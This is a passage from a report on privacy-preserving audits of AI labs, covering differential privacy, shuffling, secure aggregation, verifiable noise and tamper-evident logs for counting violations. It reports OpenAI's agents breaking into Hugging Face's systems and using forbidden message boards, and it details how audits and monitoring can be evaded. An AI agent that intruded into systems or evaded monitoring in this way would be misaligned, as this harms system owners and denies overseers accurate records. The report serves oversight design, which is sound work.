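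More reports would help, because the number of violations grows in proportion to n, while the error grows only in proportion to the square root of n. To reduce the standard deviation to 10 percent of the true count at the same rate of violations, the auditor would need about 92 million conversations. The example also assumes that every user takes part. If only one in ten did, there would be about 100 violations to detect, and the auditor's estimate would have a standard deviation of about 300.

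A larger ε would help too. *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (Pagh and Stausholm, 2021) lists values that companies have used, including up to 9 at Google and 6 and 14 in two of Apple's operating systems. With an ε of 6, the standard deviation in the example falls to about 50. But a "yes" would then mean a 29 percent chance that the sender's conversation had broken the rule, and someone who had asked a chatbot about explosives might not want to send an auditor that answer.

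Business customers could do much better, because each can act as curator for its own users. Suppose 100 firms each handle 10,000 of the conversations. If every firm counts its own violations and adds Laplace noise at an ε of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 14. The firms already hold these conversations, so no new party sees them. The auditor would learn roughly how many violations each firm had, which some firms might resist, and would have to trust all 100 firms to count honestly.

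### Why better local methods can't close the gap

Steinke explains that the gap between 1.4 and 960 arises because each person has to distort their own answer about as much as a trusted curator would distort everyone's total, and the variances of those distortions add up.

Beimel and colleagues proved that when each of n users sends a single ε-private message, the error of a count must be at least c√n/ε for some constant c, however the message is designed. One reason is that randomised response is already the most informative ε-private report possible about a yes-or-no fact, so a more elaborate message would give the auditor no extra information. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, use an earlier result that anyone who sees only a randomised response can generate every other ε-private report from it.

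Asking follow-up questions helps only if there are a great many of them. Beimel and colleagues calculated that, to keep the error constant as the number of users n grows, the number of rounds would have to grow almost as fast as √n. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) gives a sharper bound, proportional to (1/ε)·√(n·log(1/β)), where β is the chance that the error turns out larger, so greater certainty means allowing for a larger error.

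An auditor will usually want several numbers, such as a count for each safety rule. Edmonds, Nikolov and Ullman (2019) showed in *The Power of Factorization Mechanisms in Local and Central Differential Privacy* that the local model's penalty also applies to such tables. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many users in the local model, but only about twice as many in the central model when the accuracy is already high.

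### A mixer between users and auditor

The shuffle model recovers most of the lost accuracy. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) gives a protocol in which each user's device usually sends the true answer, but with a small probability λ/n sends the result of a fair coin flip instead. An independent mixer collects the reports and passes them to the auditor in random order.

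The guarantee is slightly looser than before, because it adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality that defines ε-differential privacy. Setting λ = 64·ln(4/δ)/ε² is enough for all but very small values of ε. With ε at 1 and δ at one in a million, λ is about 973, so roughly that many of the million users send a coin flip. About half of the flips are wrong, and the auditor's estimate has a standard deviation of about 22. Researchers usually want δ to be well below 1/n, but even at one in a billion the standard deviation is only 27. By comparison, chance alone would make the monthly count vary by about 32 even if the chatbot's underlying rate of violations never changed.

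A thousand coin flips are enough because the auditor receives anonymous answers, which reveal only the number of "yes" reports. The flips blur that number, which protects everybody at once. In the local model, each report needs enough randomness of its own to protect its sender.

Mixing also strengthens other kinds of noised report. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, start from reports with a local guarantee of ε₀ and show that, unless ε₀ is too large for the number of users, the mixed collection satisfies

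ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀·ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)).

The "clones" in the paper's title are reports drawn as if they came from the person an attacker is trying to identify. In the proof, each of the other users has a probability of at least e^(−ε₀) of producing one. When ε₀ is 1, a million users produce about 368,000 clones, and the ε of the shuffled collection falls from 1 to about 0.024.

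The table compares the three models for a violation rate of 0.1 percent, with δ at one in a million for the shuffle model. The standard deviations are for a million conversations.

| Model | Standard deviation at ε = 1 | Standard deviation at ε = 0.1 | Conversations needed for 10% error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.4 | 14 | 14,000 |
| Shuffle | 22 | 240 | 220,000 |
| Local | 960 | 10,000 | 92 million |

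In exchange for this accuracy, users must rely on an assumption of non-collusion, meaning that the mixer and the auditor do not secretly pool what they hold. Users can encrypt their reports so that only the auditor can read them, and the mixer can strip out internet addresses and other identifying details. But if the mixer told the auditor who sent each report, only the coin flips would still protect users. The auditor would have about 1,500 "yes" reports with names attached, and two in three would be genuine.

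A chain of mixing servers run by different organisations reduces this risk. Cheu and colleagues point out that the order is random as long as one server in the chain shuffles honestly. Each server can also prove cryptographically that it passed on the same set of messages it received. An audit needs that proof as much as the shuffling, because a server operator who favours the lab might otherwise replace some reports with "no".

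The small δ is hard to avoid. Balcer and Cheu (2020) proved in *Separating Local & Shuffled Differential Privacy via Histograms* that shuffling adds no privacy if each user sends only one message and δ is zero. *Pure Differentially Private Summation from Anonymous Messages* (2020) avoids this limit by having each user send several one-bit messages. The number of messages per user grows with log n/ε, but the error does not grow with the number of users. For an audit, a δ of one in a billion is probably easier to accept than the extra traffic.

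Monthly audits can weaken privacy over time, since twelve reports from one user at an ε of 1 can add up to an ε of 12 over a year. *Amplification by Shuffling* (Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) describes a local method for people whose answer changes only a few times. Its error grows in proportion to the number of changes, but only with the square of the logarithm of the number of periods. A mixer also helps if it stops the auditor from linking a user's reports from month to month.

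### How false reports move the count

An auditor who collects data from users depends on the users' honesty instead of the lab's log. Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed that this is a serious weakness in the local model, because users can distort a survey far more by tampering with their noised messages than by lying about their own data.

With randomised response, changing one report from "yes" to "no" lowers the estimate by

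1/(2p − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

That is about 2.16 violations when ε is 1 and about 20 when ε is 0.1. Honest reports are only weakly correlated with the truth, so the auditor has to scale up all the reports to recover the signal, which scales up the false ones too. Stricter privacy requires more scaling, so each false report has more influence.

Users with harmless conversations can even cancel out other people's violations by always answering "no". At an ε of 1, the auditor expects about 269 false "yes" reports from every thousand users with harmless conversations and subtracts them. An account that always answers "no" sends no false reports, but the auditor still subtracts its expected share, which lowers the estimate by 1/(e^ε − 1) violations. That is 0.58 when ε is 1 and 9.5 when ε is 0.1. To lower the estimate from 1,000 violations to 400, the example lab would need about 1,030 of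 these accounts at an ε of 1, or 63 at an ε of 0.1.

In a single month of the example, the noise is so large that the lab would hardly need to distort the data. Averaging over many months or many more users reduces the noise but not the distortion. With 92 million users, about one dishonest account in a thousand would still hide 60 percent of the violations.

The auditor can't solve this by looking for suspicious reports, since "no" is a normal answer. Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved that the weakness affects every local method in which users send one message each. If m of n users are dishonest, they can shift the estimated proportion by an amount on the order of m/(εn), and the auditor cannot reliably tell the resulting reports from honest reports about a different population.

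They also calculate a breakdown point, the share of dishonest users beyond which no such method gives a meaningful answer. For a yes-or-no count, it is on the order of ε. For a breakdown into d categories, it is roughly ε/√d, so with 100 types of violation and an ε of 0.1, about 1 percent of users could ruin the results, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. These figures understate the danger for rare events, because an estimate that is off by half a percentage point can still be useful if the true figure is 40 percent, but not if it is 0.1 percent.

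Some methods resist manipulation better than others that are equally accurate when users are honest. With 100 categories, the most obvious method, in which each user sends a randomised answer about every category, lets dishonest users do about ten times as much damage as the best methods do. The better methods typically reduce each user's report to a single bit.

### Who could send them

The lab has the clearest motive and the best opportunity to falsify the reports. It could create accounts or enrol the automated ones it already uses for testing. If users report through the lab's own app, it doesn't need extra accounts, because it can program the app to answer "no" for every user. The reporting software therefore has to come from someone else, such as the auditor or a business customer.

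A competitor might want to inflate the count. At an ε of 1, each account that always answers "yes" adds 1.58 violations to the count if its own conversation was harmless, so a thousand such accounts would raise a count of 1,000 to about 2,580. Users who coaxed the chatbot into breaking its rules may prefer not to report it. A business customer might hide violations that could expose it to lawsuits, or exaggerate them while negotiating a discount.

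Restricting reports to paying customers would make fake accounts more expensive, but the auditor would have to ask the lab who its paying customers are. Cheu, Smith and Ullman suggest software attestation to check that each device adds its noise correctly. This would stop a device from always answering "no" after a harmless conversation, provided the attestation also covers the program that grades the conversation. Attestation would not stop someone from having thousands of harmless conversations, which would lower the rate of violations but not the count.

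Cheu, Smith and Ullman also recommend shuffling or other cryptography that imitates the central model. In the shuffled example, a flipped report moves the estimate by almost exactly 1. An account that has a harmless conversation and always answers "no" lowers the estimate by only about 0.0005, because the auditor expects very few false "yes" reports. Hiding 600 violations this way would take more than a million fake accounts. Shuffling protects much less against a competitor, who could still double the count with a thousand false "yes" reports.

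Dishonest accounts can also weaken privacy in the shuffle model, where a user's protection depends on other people's coin flips, as Balcer and Cheu note. Fake accounts may not flip any. The auditor can compensate by setting the noise for the smallest plausible number of honest users. If only half the million were honest, each honest user would have to flip a coin about twice as often.

### Trusting the lab with secrets and with the truth

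Privacy research mostly worries that the curator will learn or leak too much, and usually assumes that the curator wants the right answer. The parties in the work of Beimel and colleagues are "honest-but-curious" (also called semi-honest), meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn private data. Steinke proposes splitting each person's data between several servers, which protects privacy if at least one of them is honest, but he notes that a single malicious party could still spoil the result.

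An auditor has nearly the opposite worry. The lab already knows the secrets, but it may not report the truth. Differential privacy does not address this. A lab that ignored its log and published 250 every month would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0, because no user's conversation could affect the figure.

Reports from users are most useful as a check on the lab's count. Suppose the example lab publishes a count of 400 under the central model, while shuffled reports from the same million users give an estimate of 1,000. The gap is 27 times the standard deviation of the shuffled estimate, so noise can't explain it. It could come from deleted records, false reports or different grading, and the auditor would know to investigate. Purely local reports could reveal such a gap only for a very large lab. With 92 million users, a gap of the same proportion would be about six standard deviations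 of the local estimate.

### Internal use

User reports can't reveal what a lab's models do inside the lab, where the lab is the only user. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have had every agent or employee send noised reports to an auditor, but the company being audited would have controlled every reporter. That is far beyond any breakdown point, the share of corrupted reports that a statistical method can tolerate.

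When a lab's internal use of AI reaches outside systems, the owners of those systems can have independent evidence of it. OpenAI's internal use reached Hugging Face, which could keep server logs that OpenAI could not edit. But the forbidden message boards that OpenAI's agents used during training were inside the company, so an auditor investigating them has to rely on OpenAI's own logs.

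## Secure aggregation and proof that the noise is honest

Only the labs know how often their agents misbehave internally, and no lab wants to publish the worst figure. An auditor could ask several labs for a joint total, but in the central model someone would still have to see every lab's count to add them up. Secure aggregation is a protocol that avoids this by revealing the sum of many parties' numbers without revealing any single number. An auditor could also use it to count violations among a million users, with an error close to the central model's 1.4 instead of the local model's 960.

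### Three labs and one total

Suppose labs A, B and C had 12, 30 and 7 serious incidents last quarter. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a method based on pairwise masking. Each pair of labs agrees on a secret random number, the mask. One lab adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. All sums are modulo 1,000, so they wrap around from 999 to 0. Here A and B share the mask 400, A and C share 150, and B and C share 700.

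| Lab | Incidents | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +400, +150 | 562 |
| B | 30 | −400, +700 | 330 |
| C | 7 | −150, −700 | 157 |

The auditor adds the three numbers and gets 1,049, which is 49 modulo 1,000. This is the true total because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The auditor can learn nothing about B's count from 330 alone, since some choice of masks would produce 330 for any count B might have had.

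If C's connection fails before it sends its number, A's and B's masks with C don't cancel, and the auditor gets 892 instead of 42. Each lab therefore splits the key to its masks beforehand and gives the pieces to the other labs, which can rebuild the key if that lab drops out. But a dishonest auditor could then pretend that C dropped out, learn C's masks and remove them from the 157 that C did send, which leaves 7. To prevent this, each lab also adds a personal mask, which it draws alone and splits in the same way. The other labs will help the auditor remove a lab's shared masks or its personal mask, but never both.

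The total still reveals something about each lab's count. Lab A can subtract its own 12 incidents and learn that B and C had 37 between them. If A and B share their counts, they can work out C's exactly. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a related attack on any system that publishes exact totals. If C leaves the scheme and the other counts stay the same, the total falls from 49 to 42, and everyone can see that C had 7.

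Noise offers only limited help with this. Pagh and Stausholm explain how each party can add a small random share (the difference between two draws from a gamma distribution) so that the shares add up to exactly the Laplace noise used in the central model. At an ε of 1, that noise hides any single incident and has a standard deviation of 1.4. But a lab wants to hide its whole count. If that count could be anything from 0 to 50, the noise would have to be 50 times larger, with a standard deviation of 71, which is more than the total it is meant to protect.

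### A lie that nobody can trace

If B reports 10 incidents instead of 30, it sends 310 and the total falls to 29. Even if the auditor later learns from another source that there were 49, the three numbers don't show which lab lied. A lab can also erase other labs' incidents. If A enters 982, which is the same as −18 modulo 1,000, the total becomes 19, which leaves out A's own 12 incidents and 18 that belonged to B and C.

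Bonawitz and colleagues say that their protocol keeps honest participants' inputs private but doesn't guarantee a correct total when some participants cheat. They leave identifying the cheaters to future work. They considered requiring zero-knowledge proofs that participants' inputs were in the allowed range, but with the best general technique they knew of in 2017, one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

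This was a reasonable choice for training a phone keyboard on people's messages. For an audit, it is a serious drawback, because a lab risks little by lying if the lie can never be traced to it. An auditor could restore some of the risk by having each lab publish a commitment to its count, then picking one lab at random each quarter to open its commitment and show the incident reports behind it. If an inspection always exposed a lie, the chance of exposure would be one in three, and a lab would on average lose by lying if it stood to lose more than twice what it could gain. But one lab each quarter would have to show the auditor its count.

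Data transfer and computing time are not obstacles to secure aggregation. In a test with 500 participants, each holding a list of 100,000 numbers, every participant exchanged about 0.95 megabytes of data. The server needed two seconds of computing, or 62 seconds if a tenth of the participants dropped out and it had to remove their masks. Three labs with one number each would exchange roughly half a kilobyte apiece, according to Bonawitz and colleagues' formula.

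### The lab and the auditor as two servers

In pairwise masking, each pair of participants shares a mask, which would be impractical for a million users. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's system, Prio, instead has each user's device split its answer into random-looking shares and send one to each of a few servers.

Suppose the example lab runs one server and the auditor runs the other, and all sums are modulo 10,000,000. A device whose conversation broke the rule has to report a 1. It picks a random number, say 6,204,118, for the lab's server and sends 3,795,883 to the auditor's. The two add up to 10,000,001, which is 1 modulo 10,000,000. Each share alone is just a random number. Each server adds up the million shares it receives and publishes the sum. If the lab's sum is 7,318,402 and the auditor's is 2,682,598, they add up to 10,001,000, so there were 1,000 violations.

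Prio doesn't add noise, but its servers can. Each server should add the full amount of noise that privacy requires, because a server that knows its own contribution can subtract it, and the noise that remains must still be enough. With two servers and an ε of 1, the standard deviation of the combined noise is 2. Steinke analyses a similar scheme in which the error grows with the square root of the number of servers, so using a few servers reduces accuracy only slightly.

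A dishonest user could try to send shares of 500 or −600. Prio's devices therefore attach a proof that the hidden answer x is 0 or 1, or equivalently that x(x − 1) = 0. The device encodes the two inputs and the output of each multiplication as three polynomials f, g and h, with h = f·g, and splits them between the servers. The servers test whether h = f·g at a random point without reconstructing x. If the device cheated, the test almost certainly fails.

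Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran Prio on five servers in five data centres and found that the servers handled reports 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy. Conventional zero-knowledge proofs slowed the servers by a factor of 267. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, each submission took 26 milliseconds of computing time on the device and less than 2 milliseconds on the servers. At that rate, the servers would process submissions from a million users in about half an hour.

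### Privacy needs one honest server, correctness needs both

Prio keeps each user's answer private as long as at least one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if every server is honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that a company could run Prio together with an external auditor or a non-profit. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it does much less to stop a lab from falsely lowering the total.

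The lab can hide 600 violations by publishing 7,317,802 instead of 7,318,402. The auditor can't detect this from its own sum, which is a random number. If the lab publishes second, it can look at the auditor's sum and choose whatever total it likes. Requiring both to commit to their sums before publishing would prevent that, but the lab could still subtract 600 before committing.

More subtly, the lab could also get honest reports rejected. Biswas and Cormode (2023), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, point out that a single dishonest server can make an honest user's report fail the validity test, and that the other server can't tell whether the user or the first server was at fault. The lab knows from its own log which conversations broke the rule. If it can link reports to accounts, it could reject the reports from 600 of those conversations and accept all the others.

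Adding servers does not solve this, since each new server is another party that could change the total. A redesign could tolerate faulty servers, but only by giving up some privacy. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh note that if s servers must produce a correct result even when k of them are faulty, privacy can hold only against groups of at most s − k − 1 servers. With two servers and one of them faulty, that limit is zero. For the total to be correct whatever the lab's server did, the auditor's server would have to be able to compute totals alone, and it could then compute the "total" for one user, revealing that user's answer. With a third server, the system could tolerate one faulty server and still keep users' answers from any single server.

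Steinke suggests that rival companies, or a trusted organisation under contract, could run the servers. A rival lab would not want to help the example lab hide violations, but it might want to add false ones. Steinke also warns that servers with different owners may share software or a hardware supplier, so one break-in could expose them all. An auditor that rented its server from the lab's own cloud provider would face this risk.

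For chat records, collusion between the lab and the auditor is mainly a danger to correctness, because an auditor who wanted to please the lab could agree with it on a false total. They could also pool their shares to learn which users had reported a violation, but the lab already has the conversations and could give them to the auditor without any cryptography. Privacy would be at greater risk if the auditor asked users something the lab didn't already know, such as whether they had followed the chatbot's medical advice and been harmed.

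### Random noise as an alibi

A lab that publishes noised figures can blame the noise when a figure turns out to be wrong. Biswas and Cormode call this a perfect alibi. Suppose the example lab had 12 violations of the gravest kind and published 0 at an ε of 0.1, and a journalist then found several of them. Laplace noise at that setting is −12 or lower about 15 percent of the time, so nobody could rule out the lab's explanation. Nobody can ask the lab to reveal the noise either, since anyone could then subtract it from the published figure and recover the exact count.

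Noise is a weaker excuse for large lies. At an ε of 1, it can't turn 1,000 violations into 400. The excuse works best when counts are small or privacy is strict, and the most serious violations are usually the rarest. Honest publishers also have a reason to want a way to prove that their noise is fair. In 2021 the state of Alabama sued the US Department of Commerce over the errors that differential privacy introduced into census data. An agency with such a proof could at least answer the suspicion that it had chosen the errors.

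Biswas and Cormode solve the problem by building the noise from coin flips that the lab and the auditor produce together but only the lab can see. With the lab as the only curator, an audit could use their protocol as follows.

1. The lab writes a 1 for every conversation that broke the rule and a 0 for every other, and publishes a commitment to each record.
2. It secretly picks a list of bits, publishes a commitment to each, and proves in zero knowledge that every one is 0 or 1.
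3. The lab and the auditor flip one public coin for each secret bit. Both commit to a random number, both reveal it, and the sum decides whether the coin is 0 or 1. The coin is fair if at least one of them chose at random.
4. Wherever the public coin is 1, the lab flips its secret bit. Wherever the coin is 0, it leaves the bit alone.
5. The lab adds the resulting bits to its count of violations and publishes the total.
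6. The auditor checks the total against the commitments.

The order of steps 2 and 3 prevents the lab from rigging the noise. If the lab committed to all zeros to keep the noise low, the final bits would be identical to the public coins, and about half of them would still be 1. If the lab picks its bits at random, the auditor can't work out the noise, because the auditor knows which bits the lab flipped but not what they were before.

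Step 6 relies on commitments that anyone can add up without opening them. In the Pedersen scheme, a commitment to x with the random number r is

Com(x, r) = g^x · h^r,

where g and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents:

Com(x₁, r₁) · Com(x₂, r₂) = Com(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂).

To account for the flips, the auditor can also turn a commitment to a bit v into a commitment to 1 − v. It then multiplies all the commitments together and compares the product with a commitment to the published total, for which the lab supplies the combined random number. If the lab has changed even one record or one bit of noise, the two don't match.

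### How many coins, and how long it takes

The sum of n fair coin flips has a binomial distribution. Biswas and Cormode use the guarantee

ε = 10 · √(ln(2/δ) / n),

so the lab needs n = 100 · ln(2/δ) / ε² coins. When ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, that is about 1,451. On average the coins add 725.5 to the count, which the auditor subtracts. What remains is noise with a standard deviation of √1,451 / 2, or about 19.

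The standard deviation of 19 is roughly 13 times that of plain Laplace noise and similar to the shuffle model's 22. An auditor could still easily tell 1,000 violations from 400. The formula is cautious, so fewer coins would probably be enough. At an ε of 0.1, the lab would need about 145,000 coins and the standard deviation would be 190, which is harder to accept.

Biswas and Cormode timed the protocol on an eight-core Apple M1 computer, with a million records and 262,144 coins. Proving that the secret bits were bits took 6.6 seconds, and checking those proofs took 6.7. The public coins took 5.0 seconds, and adding up the records and making the final check took less than half a second. The total was 18.8 seconds, excluding network time. Most of that time is proportional to the number of coins, so 1,451 coins would add only about a tenth of a second to the time for adding up the records and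 making the final check.

An audit should also require the lab to prove that each record is 0 or 1. Biswas and Cormode don't require this when they discuss a single curator, because they trust it to choose valid records. Without the proof, a lab could slip in one record with the value −600. At the speed Biswas and Cormode measured, the proof would take the lab about 25 seconds for a million records and the auditor about as long to check, which is very little time for a monthly figure.

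### What computing power and quitting can undo

Biswas and Cormode also prove that no protocol of this kind can protect against both a lab with unlimited computing power and an auditor with unlimited computing power. If one could, the lab and the auditor could use it to produce fair secret coin flips, then reveal them to get fair public ones. Earlier work had shown that two parties with unlimited power cannot do this, because one of them could always make a flip land on the side it wanted about 71 percent of the time.

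An auditor has to choose which guarantee should survive advances in computing, that the committed data stays hidden or that the lab can't change it. Pedersen commitments hide data perfectly, but they prevent the lab from changing it only while nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could. If somebody builds one in twenty years, users' records from today will stay hidden, and the lab still couldn't have faked today's proofs when it made them. The lab would need a different scheme only for new figures. Prioritizing lasting secrecy seems right for an audit that handles private conversations.

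A more immediate problem is that the lab can quit after step 4, once it knows the noise. If it dislikes the draw, it can claim that a computer crashed. Biswas and Cormode don't count this as a breach, because the auditor notices and discards the run. But if the lab may try again, it can keep quitting until the noise is favourable. Choosing the lowest of ten draws would reduce the published figure by about 29 on average. The auditor should therefore publish the number of abandoned runs, or make the lab finish each run with the coins already drawn.

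### Faster proofs since 2025

In 2023 Biswas and Cormode thought it was far from clear how to verify Laplace noise, which is more accurate than binomial noise. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty. Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and the usual methods of generating noise are hard to express in those operations.

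*VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) gives a way to prove that the noise is honest, using a whole-number version of Laplace noise. The noise is the difference between two random numbers, which the lab builds one binary digit at a time, with an independent biased coin flip for each digit. When ε is 1, the last digit is 1 with a probability of 27 percent, the next with 12 percent, then 1.8 percent and 0.03 percent. Four digits for each number are enough for a δ of one in a million. The lab makes each biased flip by combining several fair ones into a number and checking whether it is below a threshold, which is easy to prove. The resulting noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the proof no longer reduces accuracy noticeably.

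Sun and He also found that it generates proofs between 50 and about 4,000,000 times faster than the binomial protocol, although they estimated the longest of the binomial times instead of measuring them. The gain is greatest when privacy is strict. At an ε of 0.001, the binomial protocol takes more than half an hour to produce a single figure.

Sun and He's protocol also keeps the noise independent even if all the servers collude. Suppose three labs each run a server and add noise to a joint total. Each lab's noise could look normal over the years while all three secretly arranged to draw low numbers in the same months. To prevent this, the auditor supplies independent random numbers to each server. Sun and He assume that the auditor follows the protocol. If all the servers pool their shares, they can still read everyone's data, and no proof about the noise can prevent that.

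An auditor can't always avoid all this by testing the lab's noise software. In 2026, Sun and He found that someone who tampers with a differential privacy library can insert a backdoor that weakens privacy as much as they like, while the output still passes every outside test.

Similar proofs can stop users in the local model from tampering with their noised answers. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each device first commits to its data, then receives random numbers from the server and proves that it computed its noised report correctly from both. This prevents an account with a harmless conversation from answering "no" every time. The account could still withhold its report whenever the noised answer was "yes", so an auditor would have to watch for missing reports as well as false ones.

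Some kinds of noise are still hard to verify. *PAC to the Future* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to PAC privacy, a different approach that automatically works out the least noise a given calculation needs. This can preserve more accuracy for small datasets, but working out the noise takes so much computation that proving it was done correctly is difficult. Sun and He have not yet extended their method to Gaussian noise, or to calculations in which the servers must exchange several rounds of data-dependent messages, but a simple count of violations needs neither of these, nor PAC privacy.

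### Who commits to the records

All these proofs start from the records that somebody committed to, so they can't reveal that the lab deleted violations beforehand.

Biswas and Cormode count it as cheating if a server replaces the inputs it received. Their version with several servers can enforce this because each user's device publishes commitments to its shares and a proof that its answer is 0 or 1. Everyone can then see which reports are valid, so the lab can't quietly reject 600 of them or subtract 600 from its sum. Checking a user's report this way takes about ten times as much computation as in Prio. If a lab is the only curator and writes all the commitments itself, there are no commitments from users to check its inputs against.

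Commitments from users also make fake accounts much less useful. Accounts that always answer "no" can't cancel out other people's violations, as they can in the local model, because the auditor subtracts nothing for them and an account can't report less than 0.

The answers can still be false. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that reports the wrong speed. Prio can reject a report of 100,000 kilometres per hour, but not a report of 60 from a car that was doing 90. Commitments don't help either if the lab writes the reporting app, the grading program is too lenient, or many users don't take part.

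For incidents inside a lab, there are no users to make commitments. Labs A, B and C write down their own counts, and a proof can only show that they stuck to those counts. Occasionally an outsider will know about an incident, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The auditor could then ask the lab responsible to open its commitment for that quarter. If the count was 0, the auditor would know that that particular lab left out at least one incident.

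## Logs: detecting changed records and missing records

A lab that commits to its records at the end of the month has had a month to edit them. It can instead commit to each record soon after creating it by using a tamper-evident log. Any later change to this kind of log creates a mismatch that outsiders can detect. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveys existing approaches to recording what AI agents do and finds only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. A tamper-evident log can't reveal records that were never entered in it. To find those, an auditor needs a second set of records that the lab does not control.

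### From a chain of hashes to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry contains a conversation and the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. If the example lab rewrites conversation 500,000, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who has kept only the final hash can tell that an entry was changed.

Checking that one particular conversation is in the chain takes much more data, because the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million entries. Their alternative needs 3 kilobytes. It uses a Merkle tree, which works like this for eight conversations:

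1. The lab hashes each conversation, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again to get two hashes, and once more to get one. This last hash is the root.
4. The lab signs and publishes the root, along with the number of conversations.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses nearly the same tree. In the version that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify, the two kinds of hash are

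record: H(0 ‖ record)

pair: H(1 ‖ left ‖ right),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The different first digits prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

If the auditor wants to check that conversation 3 is in the log, the lab sends three hashes: one for conversation 4, one for the pair 1 and 2, and one for the group 5 to 8. The auditor hashes conversation 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and compares the outcome with the published root. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals no other conversation. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million conversations needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

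The log keeps growing, so the lab might publish a new root every hour. It then has to show, with a consistency proof, that each new version contains the old one unchanged. If it published one root after four conversations and another after eight, it sends the hash for conversations 5 to 8. The auditor combines that hash with the old root and should get the new one. Other sizes can take more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of a million conversations.

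With hourly roots, a manager who sees a bad total on the 30th can't remove violations from the 12th. If a clean-up routine erases conversations after two weeks, the lab won't be able to produce the text behind the hashes. An auditor can also use the published number of entries to know how many records to expect. This would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, who received most of their transcripts only for their third visit.

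Some deletions are legitimate, such as those a user requests. The lab can then erase the text and keep its hash, so that the root still matches. Crosby and Wallach also describe how a log-keeper can prove that it deleted only entries that an agreed rule allowed. In the example lab, that rule should require a signed request from the user, because otherwise the lab could label 600 violations as user deletions.

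All this works only if somebody checks the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log-keeper can tamper undetected with any entry it knows nobody will audit. The process takes little computing power. Their prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, so it could process the example lab's entries for the whole month in about ten minutes.

### Witnesses against a second version of the log

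Certificate Transparency helps detect mistakes by the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, which sometimes issue a certificate to the wrong party. These companies submit their certificates to public logs, and a website's owner can search the logs for certificates the owner never requested.

A dishonest log-keeper can defeat the search by keeping two logs. The example lab could show its users a log with all 1,000 violations and the auditor one with 400. Users would get valid inclusion proofs, the auditor would get valid consistency proofs, and the lab would sign both sets of roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap but leave the remedy to other work. Until there is one, they say, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

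If the lab gives people different roots, they can expose it by comparing them. Crosby and Wallach want users to pass each root to several auditors as soon as they receive it, so that a user who later colludes with the log-keeper can't help it change earlier records. Alternatively, independent witnesses can sign each new root after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets an auditor's software check for enough of these signatures before accepting an inclusion proof.

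According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a single witness can establish that a log only ever grows, but ruling out a second version of the log takes a quorum of witnesses. Suppose the auditor requires signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses. Any two groups of 10 have at least five members in common, and an honest witness won't sign two contradictory roots. The lab would need at least five dishonest witnesses to get enough signatures for both versions.

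transparency.dev reports that 15 custodians have such devices, although one team, TrustFabric, stands behind the whole network. An audit would need witnesses from several unconnected organisations. They would see only roots and consistency proofs, so they would cost users no privacy, but they would also have no way of noticing that a conversation was missing.

### Records that never reach the log

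If the example lab's software discards 600 violating conversations before hashing them, the log will contain 999,400 records. Its roots will be consistent, and every witness will sign them.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography can't show that a log is complete. The proof compares a history in which the lab recorded everything with one in which there was one more violation and the lab left it out. The lab's log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both, and a verdict of "complete" would be wrong in the second. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the roots are also the same in both, so they can't help the auditor tell the two histories apart.

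An auditor can show that a log is incomplete with one authentic outside record of a conversation that the log lacks. Supporting a claim that the log is complete is much harder, because the auditor needs outside records that would reveal any omission.

Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its result for the omissions is what the proof predicts.

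*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. *HANSARD* (2026) offers a partial remedy for missing records. It places recorders at the points an agent must pass through to act, such as calls to tools and messages to other agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing number shows that an entry was lost or removed. But numbering can't reveal activity on a channel that has no recorder. METR found this kind of gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

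From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require many high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. But as Zhao notes, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

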